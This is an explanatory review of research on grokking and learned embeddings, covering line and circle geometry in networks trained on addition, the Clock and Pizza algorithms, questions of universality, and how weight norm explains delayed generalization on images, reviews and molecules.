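# Extending the analysis of learned embeddings from arithmetic tasks to language and vision

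## What is being extended, and why it might or might not carry over

Representation-level analysis tries to explain a neural network's behavior from the geometry of its representations, the vectors of numbers that encode an input at some point inside the network. When these vectors are treated as points in space, those for related inputs may lie along a line, at the corners of a parallelogram or around a circle. The analyst then asks whether that shape accounts for what the network gets right. This approach is more detailed than studying only the network's outputs, but less detailed than tracing every weight.

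The analysis of learned embeddings has produced its clearest results in very small networks that learn arithmetic. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained networks on small, artificially generated tables of operations. In some runs the network memorized its training examples but stayed at chance on all others until long afterwards, when it reached perfect scores on those too. They called this delayed generalization grokking. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, plotted the vectors that such a network had learned for each number, and saw a circle appear as the network began to generalize. Language models and image models also encode their inputs as vectors, so researchers have looked for similar shapes there, but nobody knows in advance what shape a good representation of a word or a photograph should have.

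### From token to answer

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, takes in a sequence of tokens, which may be symbols, words, pieces of words or numbers. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network received each problem's two numbers and an equals sign as three tokens.

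A number token starts out as a list of 113 entries, with a 1 in the token's position and 0 everywhere else. Any two such lists are equally far apart, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes just before 6. The network multiplies the list by a learned matrix, which amounts to looking up a vector of 128 numbers, called the token's embedding. Embeddings begin as random numbers, and training adjusts them.

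The residual stream is the running vector that each layer reads and adds to. It starts as the token's embedding plus a vector that marks the token's position. From this starting vector, x₀, the model computes x₁ = x₀ + attention, then x₂ = x₁ + MLP. Attention moves information between positions, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of simple units, combines it. A final matrix turns x₂ into 113 scores, one for each possible answer. At the equals sign, for example, the stream starts with no information about 100 or 20. Attention brings in both, and the MLP computes what the final matrix uses to give 7 the highest score. Analysts can examine the stream at any depth.

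### Tools for finding a shape and for testing it

Points in 128 dimensions can't be viewed directly, but principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which they spread out most, and plotting them along the first two gives a two-dimensional picture. The method is older than transformers. Elman used it in 1991 to follow the internal state of a small network as it processed a sentence word by word, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026). However, Liu and colleagues caution that no dimensionality reduction method is guaranteed to find the structure that is there, which makes it hard to show that a network lacks structure.

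A Fourier feature is a component of a representation that varies as a sine or cosine of some quantity, with a given period. For example, cos(2πh/12) and sin(2πh/12) place each hour h of a clock on a circle, so 11 o'clock is close to 1 o'clock even though the numbers differ by ten. Adding three hours is then a quarter turn around the circle.

A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to read a property off a representation. For example, a probe might be trained to predict the length of a sentence from vectors in the middle of a language model. Barez and colleagues describe how probing studies, most of them from 2016 to 2019, built up a large catalogue of information that networks contain. They also warn that researchers need to be careful about what they conclude from finding such information, since a probe can succeed on information the network never uses.

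Causal interventions address that gap by changing a representation inside a running network and checking whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. Nanda and colleagues identified ten directions in the MLP's activity that matched sines and cosines of the sum. Removing those ten raised the network's error above that of uniform guessing. Removing everything else instead cut the error by half.

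### What arithmetic offers the analyst

An algorithmic task is one whose answers follow an exact, known rule over a small, closed set of symbols. Modular addition is the standard example, and several of its properties make learned embeddings easier to analyze.

Because the rule is exact, every answer is either right or wrong, and a proposed mechanism either computes the rule or doesn't. The closed vocabulary also allows exhaustive testing. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible problems, and Nanda and colleagues trained on 30 percent of them and tested on the rest. Language models can't be tested exhaustively because no one can list every possible sentence.

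A good representation is also known, or at least derivable. For ordinary addition, the numbers can be placed at equal steps along a straight line. Liu and colleagues could therefore define the quality of a representation as the share of the rule's permitted parallelograms that appear in the embeddings. They point out that researchers otherwise judge representations by rather vague semantic meanings or by performance on a later task.

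Finally, the tokens in arithmetic tasks start out unrelated, so if the embeddings of 5 and 6 end up as neighbours, training on the task caused it. In contrast, two photographs of the same handwritten digit share many pixels before any training. Words begin with random embeddings in a new language model, but they appear in all kinds of text, so an orderly arrangement of number words could come from counting, prices, dates or simply the other words that appear near them.

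### Reasons to expect transfer

The hope that findings will carry over rests largely on the universality hypothesis, that different models form analogous features and circuits on different tasks. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposes it as one of three deliberately speculative claims. A feature here is a direction in representation space that tracks some property of the input, and a circuit is a set of features with the weights that connect them. The paper reports neurons that detect curves, and others that detect a change from coarse to fine pattern, in four image networks of different design. It calls this evidence "anecdotal" and also raises a difficulty with the earlier literature. A detector for fur and a detector for dog bodies would respond to many of the same pictures, so a correlation between two networks does not establish that they share a feature.

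Olah and colleagues wrote that if the universality hypothesis held in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a few models of special importance to society. They also allowed for intermediate cases, where some lessons transfer and others have to be learned again for each model. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) notes that work on language models often implicitly assumes a related kind of universality, in which attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) with the same patterns appear in different models.

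The other argument for small models is that people can explain them completely. Few would think to look for trigonometry in a network that adds whole numbers, but once researchers have found it in one, they know what to measure in the next. Nanda and colleagues offered their work as a proof of concept for explaining abrupt changes in behaviour by reverse-engineering the mechanism.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, connected the two arguments and then tested the connection. They reasoned that if universality holds, insights from small models will transfer to the models that people use, and if it fails, the field should put its effort into automated methods that work directly on large models. Their test tasks were finite groups, which are sets of operations where doing one and then another always amounts to a single operation in the set. Modular addition is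 one group, and the 120 ways of rearranging five objects form another. They worked out one procedure for all of these groups, in which the network turns each of the two input operations into a matrix, multiplies the matrices, and gives the highest score to the answer whose inverse, multiplied by the product, gives the identity. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, which explains the circle.

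Networks trained from different random starting points all used this procedure, but they differed in which families of matrices they used, how many they used, and the order in which they learned them. Chughtai and colleagues took this as evidence against strong universality, the view that the same features and circuits arise in all similarly trained models. They saw compelling support for weak universality, the view that common principles exist but each model implements them somewhat arbitrarily. A review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), interprets the evidence the same way.

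Results from larger models are just as mixed, partly because they concern different things. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) reports a finding that only 1 to 5 percent of neurons were universal across five GPT-2 language models with different random seeds. But two networks can represent the same circle with entirely different neurons, so a count of matching neurons is weak evidence about shared geometry. *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* looked for features shared between pairs of large vision models and found that a few hundred per pair typically recovered 89 to 98 percent of the full circuits' classification accuracy. By contrast, *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* found differences between model families in how language models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters judge which of two numbers is larger. The Qwen models did it in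 much the same way at every size, while models from other families spread the computation over many components and did it earlier.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that researchers rarely distinguish between universality of features, of circuits and of algorithms. It finds that networks can share an algorithm even when their inner workings vary. A circle in an arithmetic network is therefore a good reason to look for circles in how language and vision networks represent cyclic concepts, though it is poor evidence that they will be there.

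### Reasons for doubt

Researchers choose toy tasks because they can solve them. Critics in AI safety object that if a person can write a short program for a task, nobody needed a neural network for it, and the mechanism was always going to be easy to guess. They say networks are useful for tasks where no such program exists. Defenders reply that the sciences have often reached theories of hard cases by studying simple ones first. Potts, a Stanford linguist, partly agrees with both sides in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He thinks AI urgently needs scientific theories, and compares doing without them to doing epidemiology without genetics. But he also wants researchers to analyse problems that matter, not only toy problems that demonstrate a method in the hope that someone else will apply it.

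Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that a single circuit solves their task, whereas larger models use more circuits, and larger ones, to solve much harder tasks. They also acknowledge that their analysis took a great deal of manual work and that the measures they built from it apply only to small networks on that one task.

Language also has no single rule like addition. Liu and colleagues measure representation quality against a list of the parallelograms that should exist, which they can derive from the rules of addition. For words such as "king", "Tuesday" or "1987", researchers would have to choose which relations count, and different parts of a text call for different ones. Liu and colleagues' wider conclusion, that a representation enables generalization when it reflects structure in the data, may well be true of language, but it is much harder to test when people disagree about what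 that structure is.

The training setup may also affect what carries over. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks did not grok without weight decay (a steady pressure towards small weights) or some other form of regularization, and that the delay vanished when they supplied enough data. Liu and colleagues suggest that grokking is a symptom of badly tuned settings. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) induced grokking on images, language and molecules, but attributes its dramatic form on algorithmic data to representation learning, which leaves open how much the geometry matters elsewhere. These findings concern the delay in generalization more than the shape of the embeddings. However, the setup can influence the shape too, since the simplest model of Liu and colleagues adds the two embeddings before doing anything else, which favours parallelograms from the start.

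They reply that any function that ignores the order of its two inputs can be written as a function of a sum, once each input is suitably transformed. Multiplication, for instance, becomes addition after taking logarithms. They also found the circle in a transformer that had no such addition built in. Their reply is fair for tasks where order does not matter, but word order matters in most sentences.

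### Four claims that need separate evidence

Reports of a circle or a line in a large model tend to conflate several claims, and evidence for one seldom supports another.

PCA plots and probes can support the claim that a shape is present, but this evidence is weaker than it looks if a researcher tried many projections and showed only the best one. Nanda and colleagues described the periodic patterns in their network as merely suggestive evidence and looked for more.

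**Its origin is explained.** This requires an account of what in the data or the training produces the shape, preferably one that predicts when the shape will not appear. Liu and colleagues had such an account for addition, a simplified theory that predicted how much training data a network needs before its embeddings line up. In language, the shape may come from the task, the statistics of the text, or both.

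Showing that a model computes with a geometric structure it has learned requires a causal intervention, because a language model could represent the days of the week in a circle and still answer questions about them in some other way.

**A measurement of the representation should predict generalization**, meaning how well the network will do on inputs it has not seen. Liu and colleagues could predict accuracy from the embeddings in their toy model. Nanda and colleagues tracked measures that improved before the test score did, but said they had no general way to predict when the score would jump. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (Hwang and Park, 2026) reports that networks generalize while they are acquiring the symmetries of the task (for instance, that swapping the two numbers in a sum doesn't change the answer), and that the orderly geometry forms only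 afterwards. If that is right, a tidy circle in the embeddings may appear too late to be a good predictor of generalization.

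## Lines and circles in networks trained on addition

It is not obvious why a network that has memorized its training examples would start getting other examples right. Liu and colleagues looked for the explanation in the embeddings, and built a model simple enough to derive mathematically where its embeddings should end up.

### The toy model

The toy model gives each number a learned embedding, adds the embeddings of the two inputs, and passes the total to a decoder, a small multilayer perceptron. Its answer to a + b is Dec(E_a + E_b), where E_a is the embedding of a. Training adjusts both the embeddings and the decoder. The task is ordinary addition of the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1. Because i + j and j + i count as one problem, there are p(p + 1)/2 problems, or 55 when p is 10. The target for each sum is an arbitrary fixed vector or a class label, so the targets don't indicate that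 7 lies between 6 and 8.

Suppose the network correctly answers two training problems, 6 + 8 and 5 + 9. The decoder then gives the output for 14 when it receives either E_6 + E_8 or E_5 + E_9. If the decoder is injective, meaning that it never gives the same output for two different inputs, these two sums must be the same vector, which means the four embeddings form a parallelogram. The same argument applies to any two training problems with the same answer. Two training problems with different answers can't form a parallelogram, because the decoder would receive the same vector for both and get at least one wrong.

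Injectivity is a strong assumption because a real decoder can learn to give the same output for two inputs that are far apart, which is one way for a network to memorize. Liu and colleagues found that most trained networks fell well short of the ideal and formed fewer parallelograms than their training data implied.

### A worked example with four numbers

The numbers 0 to 3 give ten addition problems. Suppose the network trains on five of them: 0 + 2, 1 + 1, 1 + 3, 2 + 2 and 1 + 2. (This is a slightly smaller training set than one that Liu and colleagues analyze.)

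Both 0 + 2 and 1 + 1 equal 2, so E_0 + E_2 = 2E_1, and the embedding of 1 lies halfway between those of 0 and 2. Both 1 + 3 and 2 + 2 equal 4, so E_1 + E_3 = 2E_2, and the embedding of 2 lies halfway between those of 1 and 3. The step from each embedding to the next is therefore the same. If a is the embedding of 0 and b is the step, then E_k = a + kb, so the four embeddings are evenly spaced on a straight line.

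The training set included 1 + 2 but not 0 + 3. E_1 + E_2 and E_0 + E_3 both equal 2a + 3b, so the decoder receives the same vector for both problems. It has already learned to output 3 for that vector, so the network answers 0 + 3 correctly.

The other four problems are 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 3 + 3. No training problem has their answers, which are 0, 1, 5 and 6. The decoder was therefore never trained on the parts of the line where these totals fall, and it can't extrapolate to them because the targets are arbitrary. Even with perfectly arranged embeddings, the network can be relied on for only six of the ten problems.

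### Scoring a representation

The representation quality index (RQI) is the share of permitted parallelograms that the embeddings contain. Evenly spaced points on a line score 1, and random embeddings almost always score 0. The numbers 0 to 3 have three permitted parallelograms, and training on the five problems produces all of them. The RQI is therefore 1, even though the network still cannot solve four problems.

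Liu and colleagues therefore also calculate a predicted accuracy. They count the training problems, add every unseen problem that a parallelogram connects to a training problem, and divide by the total number of problems. For the example above, this gives 6/10. In networks with p = 10 where each embedding was a single number, the prediction closely matched the accuracy they measured.

This is good evidence that the geometry accounts for generalization in the toy model, but the match depends on the embeddings having only one dimension. With many dimensions, the embeddings could form a perfect line in one dimension and be random in the rest. The RQI would then be close to 0, but the network could still generalize well if its decoder learned to ignore the random dimensions. Liu and colleagues point this out and leave a better index to future work.

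### What sets the waiting time

The proofs describe where the embeddings end up if training goes perfectly. To explain how long this takes, Liu and colleagues borrowed from physics the idea of an effective theory, a simplified law that captures a system's behaviour without tracking all of its parts. Their theory leaves out the decoder and assumes that training moves the embeddings only towards completing the parallelograms that the training set implies.

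The theory's effective loss is the average of the squared distance between the two totals, |E_i + E_j − E_m − E_n|², over all those parallelograms, divided by the sum of the squared lengths of all the embeddings. Without that division, shrinking the embeddings towards zero would be enough to lower the loss.

Because the loss is quadratic, the motion of the embeddings separates into independent patterns of displacement, each decaying exponentially at its own rate. The rates are the eigenvalues of the loss's matrix of second derivatives. The two smallest are always zero, because shifting or stretching the whole line leaves every parallelogram intact. All the other patterns must decay before the points line up, so the slowest of them determines how long this takes. Its rate is the third-smallest eigenvalue, λ₃, and the time is proportional to 1/λ₃.

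In the four-number example, if the squared lengths add up to 1, λ₃ is 2. In the slowest pattern, 0 and 3 are displaced in one direction and 1 and 2 in the other. Adding 0 + 3 to the training set supplies an equation that opposes exactly this pattern, which raises λ₃ to 4 and halves the predicted time for the line to form. If 2 + 2 is missing instead, only one parallelogram remains and λ₃ is 0. Nothing then fixes the position of 3, so the line never forms.

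The same reasoning explains why a network needs a minimum amount of data. With p = 10 there are ten positions to fix, but the line's location and spacing are free, so the training set must supply eight independent equations. If k training problems share an answer, they supply k − 1 equations. A random 40 percent of the 55 problems is 22 problems, which supply slightly more than eight equations on average, while 30 percent would supply about five. Some equations follow from others, so training sets of the same size can differ in whether they determine the line. Liu and colleagues calculated the probability that a random training set determines the line and found that it rises steeply at a training fraction of around 0.4.

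Training runs of the toy model showed a transition at the same fraction. Above it, λ₃ grows with the amount of data, which agrees with Power and colleagues' finding that networks grok sooner with more examples. The predicted waiting times matched the measured ones only in their general trend, and Liu and colleagues suggest that this may be because the theory leaves out the decoder. Still, the theory explains where the line comes from, and the experiments could have contradicted its predicted threshold.

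### Four outcomes of training

The decoder strongly affects whether there is a delay. Liu and colleagues trained the toy model with many combinations of settings and sorted the runs into four phases by when accuracy passed 90 percent on the training problems and on the held-out validation problems.

| Phase | Training accuracy above 90% within 100,000 steps | Validation accuracy above 90% within 100,000 steps | Gap between the two |
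|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Yes | Yes | Under 1,000 steps |
| Grokking | Yes | Yes | 1,000 steps or more |
| Memorization | Yes | No | – |
| Confusion | No | No | – |

When the decoder learns quickly and the embeddings slowly, the decoder fits the training problems before the embeddings line up, and the network memorizes. When the decoder learns extremely slowly, the network generalizes, but late. Comprehension requires embeddings that learn faster than the decoder, but not by too much. A fast decoder with strong weight decay leads to confusion, because it can't fit even the training set. Starting with the embeddings close together also helped, while training on small batches hurt.

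In maps of these settings, grokking lies between comprehension and memorization. The same four phases appeared in networks trained to combine permutations and in networks trained on handwritten digits, which the next section covers. The cut-offs of 90 percent and 1,000 steps are conventions, so the borders between phases are less definite than they may appear.

### From a line to a circle

A network that adds modulo 53 can't arrange its number embeddings in a straight line. If every pair of numbers with the same sum modulo 53 had the same total embedding, each number's embedding would be one fixed step b from the previous number's, and 53 steps would lead back to the start. Then 53b = 0, so b would be zero and every number would have the same embedding.

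Liu and colleagues trained a transformer on this task, with a 256-dimensional embedding for each of the 53 numbers. While the transformer was only memorizing, neither PCA nor t-SNE, another method of reducing dimensions, showed any order in the embeddings. The circle emerged in the first two principal components as validation accuracy rose, and had formed by the time accuracy was perfect.

The picture's appearance at the right moment is only correlational evidence, but Liu and colleagues also tested whether the network could work with fewer dimensions. They kept only the part of each embedding along the first few principal components of the finished network, and this was enough for 99 percent accuracy. This shows that a few dimensions carry what the network needs, but not how the rest of the network uses them. Part of the final shape was already present in the random starting embeddings,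 when viewed along the directions that later mattered. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that training works partly by removing the other dimensions.

With a high rate of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the decoder during training, the transformer generalized in under 1,000 steps, without grokking.

### Adding by trigonometry

Nanda and colleagues worked out what the layers after the embeddings do with the circle. Their transformer, which adds modulo 113, uses a few frequencies w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number. Each frequency arranges the 113 numbers around its own circle, and the network follows the same steps for each.

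1. The embedding matrix turns a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), which are the coordinates of two points on the circle.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine them with the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and with the corresponding identity for the sine. The result is the point whose angle is the sum of the two angles.
3. For each candidate answer c, the output matrix computes cos(w(a + b − c)). This is greatest when c equals a + b modulo 113.
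4. The network adds these scores across its frequencies and picks the candidate with the highest total.

The fourth step is necessary because a single circle separates the candidates poorly. The right answer scores 1 and its closest rivals score 0.998, so a little noise could change which one scores highest. But a candidate that scores close to 1 on one circle generally scores much lower on another, so adding the scores from several circles widens the margin. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied in most detail used five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Its embeddings contained a sixth frequency that the later layers hardly used, so an account of the computation based on the embeddings alone would have been slightly wrong.

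Several findings support this description. A formula with only five terms, one cosine for each frequency, accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the network's output scores. Of the 512 units in the MLP, 433 closely followed simple products of sines and cosines at a single frequency. When the researchers replaced those units with the formulas, the network's error rose by only 3 percent and its accuracy did not change. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the error sharply, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70 percent. Removing directions from the MLP had much the same effect. These interventions are causal evidence that this network computes with the circles, which the plots of Liu and colleagues could not provide.

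### Measuring progress before the test score moves

After identifying the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues measured how much of it was in place at each point in training. They used two progress measures, which are quantities that change gradually while the test score stays flat. Restricted loss is the network's error when only the five key frequencies remain in its output. Excluded loss is its error on the training problems when those five are removed and everything else remains. Removing them should have little effect on a network that has memorized its examples, but a network that uses the trigonometric algorithm should do badly without them.

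During the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the training set), excluded loss fell along with training error, so the network was memorizing. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test errors hardly changed. The network was building the general algorithm alongside what it had memorized. Test error dropped only when the network lost its memorized solution, from about epoch 9,400 to 14,000. Nanda and colleagues attribute this stage to weight decay, because the trigonometric solution needs smaller weights than the memorized one.

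The test score therefore jumped suddenly at the end of a long and fairly steady process. This process may also explain why the circle appears so late in plots of the embeddings. The embeddings became sharply more concentrated on a few frequencies during the final stage, after most of the algorithm was in place, and until then other components could have obscured the circle in a PCA plot.

The measures are hard to use for forecasting because they rely on five frequencies that the researchers took from the finished network. Networks trained from other starting points can settle on different frequencies, so someone watching a new run would not know in advance which ones to track.

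### One circle, two procedures

Zhong, Liu and colleagues showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that circular embeddings are not enough to establish that a network uses the trigonometric algorithm. They trained transformers to add modulo 59 and compared an ordinary one with a version whose attention always gave both inputs equal weight. The embeddings of both networks formed nearly perfect circles, but their outputs behaved differently.

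Zhong and colleagues use the name Clock for the procedure that Nanda and colleagues had found, because it adds angles as a clock hand does. The Clock has to multiply the coordinates of one input by those of the other, which attention makes possible. With constant attention, a network can more easily average the two inputs' points on the circle, which gives a point inside it. Zhong and colleagues call the procedure that starts from this average the Pizza.

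A clock face shows how averaging can be used to add. The midpoint between 2 and 3 lies near the rim, towards half past two, and the midpoint between 1 and 4 lies in the same direction but closer to the centre. The midpoint between 8 and 9 lies directly opposite, towards half past eight, and 8 + 9 is also 5 on a clock. Every pair that adds up to 5 has its midpoint on this line through the centre, and each other sum has its own line. To find the sum, the network only has to identify the nearest line. The regions around the lines look like slices of pizza.

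This procedure fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. The Clock's score for a candidate c is cos(w(a + b − c)). The Pizza's score is the same expression multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which shrinks towards zero as the two inputs approach opposite sides.

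Zhong and colleagues used that factor to distinguish the procedures. Their measure, distance irrelevance, is low when the score of the right answer depends on how far apart the inputs are. It was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the ordinary one. They also checked whether small changes to the two embeddings affected the output in the same way, as they should under the Pizza. The similarity was 99 percent in the constant-attention network and 33 percent in the ordinary one. When they kept only one circle in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained over 99 percent of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula about 75 percent. The network's accuracy was 33 percent with one circle and 91 percent with three, so the extra circles were making up for the pairs it confuses when it has only one.

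Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention between these extremes and found that the learned algorithm switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock as attention grew stronger. In wider networks, the switch happened at a higher attention strength.

Zhong and colleagues also found many networks whose embeddings did not form a clean circle. By their strict criterion, only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers they trained had circular embeddings, as did 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers. Some of the other networks had embeddings that formed lines or looping three-dimensional curves and still reached perfect accuracy, which shows that a network can generalize on addition without a circle. The researchers left the analysis of these networks to future work.

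### The case for a common account

In 2025 a group centred on McGill University and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, argued that the differences between Clock and Pizza are superficial. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* compares the networks' computation to the Chinese remainder theorem, an old result about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a small set, and the two sets have only one number in common.

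On this account, each frequency in a network does something similar but less exact. A unit tuned to one frequency is active when the answer falls within one stretch of that frequency's circle, and combining several frequencies gives one candidate answer a clearly higher score than the others. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Logarithmic curves closely fitted the frequency counts from Clock networks, Pizza networks and plain multilayer perceptrons.

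The McGill group also disagrees with Nanda and colleagues about the first layer of the MLP. Nanda and colleagues described its units as products of waves in a and b, but the McGill group found that a sum of one wave in a and one wave in b fits nearly all of them. Some of this disagreement may arise because the McGill group measured the signal entering each unit, while Nanda and colleagues measured its output after the unit had set negative values to zero, an operation that can create products from sums.

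Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, studied the shape that all the units of one frequency form together, rather than single units. They proved that if each unit's two waves are aligned, the group's activity depends only on the sum of the two embeddings, and the inputs fill a flat disc, as in the Pizza. If the alignments are independent, the activity depends on each input separately, and the shape is a torus, like the surface of a ring. They then examined a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released. Both had discs in the first layer, with two dimensions explaining more than 99 percent of the variation. A torus appeared only in a design that receives the two embeddings side by side instead of added or mixed by attention. They also trained hundreds of networks themselves, found that the constant-attention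 and ordinary transformers looked very similar, and concluded that the Clock as originally described does not arise naturally.

Their own measurements support a more cautious conclusion. On their measure of how the waves align, where 0 means identical, the two kinds of transformer differed by about 0.03, compared with 0.29 for the least similar pair of designs. The small difference was still statistically significant. On the gradient measure that Zhong and colleagues devised, the difference was 0.78, which is listed as very strong in the paper's table. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also report that some first-layer units in the ordinary transformers respond to a + b directly, which they attribute to attention acting as a weak extra source of multiplication.

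*Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, a short companion abstract by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, fits this evidence better. It states that both kinds of transformer contain Pizza-like units in the first layer and Clock-like interactions in later layers and in the output. All three papers have largely the same authors, so they don't confirm one another independently.

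Much of the dispute is about how closely two networks must match to count as using the same algorithm. There is good evidence that these networks all place numbers on circles of a few frequencies and combine the circles to single out an answer. But they differ measurably in how they combine the two inputs, and the embeddings alone don't show which method a given network uses.

### Limits of the effective theory

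Liu and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their theory that shows up with circular representations. The effective loss uses straight-line distance to judge whether two totals match, but the network gives the same answer for both whenever the decoder treats them alike. Two midpoints in the same pizza slice can be far apart and still produce the same answer. A circular representation can therefore work perfectly without containing any of the exact parallelograms that the theory counts. Liu and colleagues suggest using a distance measure that accounts for the decoder, but they did not develop one.

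The built-in addition step is another limit, and experiments by Zhong and colleagues suggest that its effect is large. They compared two networks with one hidden layer, one that added the two embeddings and one that received them side by side. The side-by-side network was less likely to form circles, and its scores depended much less on the distance between the inputs. The derivation of the effective loss is also narrow, since it assumes a linear decoder that learns infinitely slowly.

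Adding the embeddings also restricts the toy model to commutative operations, where order does not matter. To handle other operations, Liu and colleagues represented each element by a matrix and multiplied the matrices instead of adding embeddings. They tested this on the six ways of rearranging three objects, which give 36 problems. Deducing a new parallelogram now takes three known ones instead of two, and the critical training fraction rose to about 0.5. The networks also scored higher than predicted from their parallelograms, so Liu and colleagues concluded that another mechanism must also help them generalize.

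## Delayed generalization on images, reviews and molecules

Images, film reviews and molecules come with no list of the parallelograms that a good representation should contain. "Omnigrok: Grokking Beyond Algorithmic Data", a 2022 follow-up to the effective theory, reproduced the delay between memorizing and generalizing on these kinds of data. However, it explained the delay by the overall size of a network's weights, not by the geometry of its embeddings.

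### The first run on handwritten digits

Liu and colleagues made the first attempt to produce delayed generalization on images, in the same paper as the effective theory. They used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. A network with ordinary settings learns to recognize these digits without noticeable delay, so they trained on only 1,000 images and multiplied the network's random initial weights by a constant greater than 1. Earlier studies had found that networks with large initial weights fit their training data easily but generalize poorly. With both changes, the network quickly fitted its 1,000 training images, and its accuracy on other images improved much later.

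To map the four phases of training on MNIST, they varied the weight decay and the learning rate of the last layer. They treated this layer as the decoder, though they acknowledged that the boundary between encoder and decoder is less clear in such a network. They also lowered the threshold for generalization to 60 percent validation accuracy. Enough weight decay removed the delay in generalization, as it had in the arithmetic transformer.

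An appendix to the paper applies a version of the effective theory to images, using pairs of images with the same label in place of parallelograms. If f(x) is the representation of image x, the loss is the sum of |f(x) − f(y)|² over all such pairs, divided by the sum of |f(x)|² over all images. Liu and colleagues gave each MNIST image a random position in a plane and trained on this loss alone for 100 steps. Images of the same digit gathered around a single point, and different digits stayed apart. This resembles neural collapse, which other researchers had observed in the last layers of trained image classifiers.

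The appendix formulates the idea for images, but the result is much weaker than the one for addition. The loss pulls together images that share a label, so their grouping is to be expected. Unlike the theory for addition, the image version also gives no minimum amount of training data.

### Three datasets

*Omnigrok*, the follow-up paper, used the same combination of scarce data and enlarged initial weights on three datasets, including IMDb and QM9. An LSTM (long short-term memory), an older type of network that reads a text one word at a time, classified film reviews from IMDb as positive or negative. A graph network, which passes information between bonded atoms, predicted the polarizability of small molecules from the QM9 database, or how easily an electric field displaces their electrons.

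| Dataset | Network | Training examples | Initial weights relative to standard | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Multilayer perceptron | 1,000 | Enlarged (9 times in one series of runs) | Test accuracy rose long after the network had fitted the training set |
| IMDb | LSTM | 1,000 | 6 times | Training set fitted within about 100 steps, generalization from about 1,000 |
| QM9 | Graph network | 200 | 3 times | Test error fell sharply at about 10,000 steps |

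The MNIST result was the clearest of the three, but it depended on the choice of loss function. The main runs minimized squared error instead of cross-entropy, the more usual loss for classification. After a reviewer questioned this, Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with cross-entropy and had to enlarge the initial weights by a factor of 100 to see a delay. Test accuracy then rose early to between 30 and 40 percent, stayed there for a long time, and eventually reached about 75 percent. Guessing would give 10 percent, so this network had partly generalized before the plateau, unlike a typical network trained on arithmetic.

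Liu and colleagues describe the effect on IMDb as weak, and the improvement there was less sudden than on MNIST. Their comparison also changed two settings at once, since the run with enlarged weights used weight decay and the run with standard weights did not. On QM9 the error dropped late and sharply, but the network was predicting a quantity, so there was no jump from guessing to perfect scores.

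For reviews and molecules, delayed generalization also required small training sets. With plenty of data, training and test error changed with the size of the weights in much the same way, so this kind of delay could not arise.

### How the size of the weights could cause a delay

The weight norm w is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, so it measures how large the weights are overall. To study its effect, Liu and colleagues held the norm fixed during training by rescaling the weights after every step. They repeated this for many values of the norm and recorded the training and test losses the network reached at each.

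The training loss plotted against the weight norm is shaped like an L. It is high when the weights are too small to fit the data, and close to zero above a certain norm. The test loss is shaped like a U, with its lowest point near some norm w_c. A network whose norm is well above w_c can therefore fit its training data perfectly and still do badly on new data.

Suppose a network starts with norm w₀, well above w_c. It soon finds a nearby set of weights that fits the training data. From then on the training loss is almost flat and hardly pushes the weights in any direction, so weight decay is the only force left. Weight decay of strength γ shrinks the weights at a rate proportional to their size:

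dw/dt = −γw, which gives w(t) = w₀e^(−γt).

The network generalizes when its norm has come down to w_c. Setting w(t) equal to w_c and taking logarithms gives the delay:

t = ln(w₀/w_c)/γ.

If the network starts at twice the ideal norm, the delay is ln 2/γ, or about 0.69/γ. That is about 23 units of time with weak weight decay (γ = 0.03) and about 0.7 units with γ = 1. If γ is zero, the norm never shrinks and the network never generalizes. The starting norm matters much less than the weight decay, because starting at four times the ideal norm would only double the delay.

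Liu and colleagues tested this with a small network that learned to imitate another network with random weights. Test loss was lowest at a weight norm close to the standard initial norm, so doubling the initial weights made w₀/w_c about 2. Without weight decay, the network with doubled weights did not generalize. With a weight decay of γ = 0.03 it generalized late, and with γ = 1 much sooner. The time to fit the training data did not depend on γ, but the time to reach 95 percent on test data was inversely proportional to γ, as the formula predicts.

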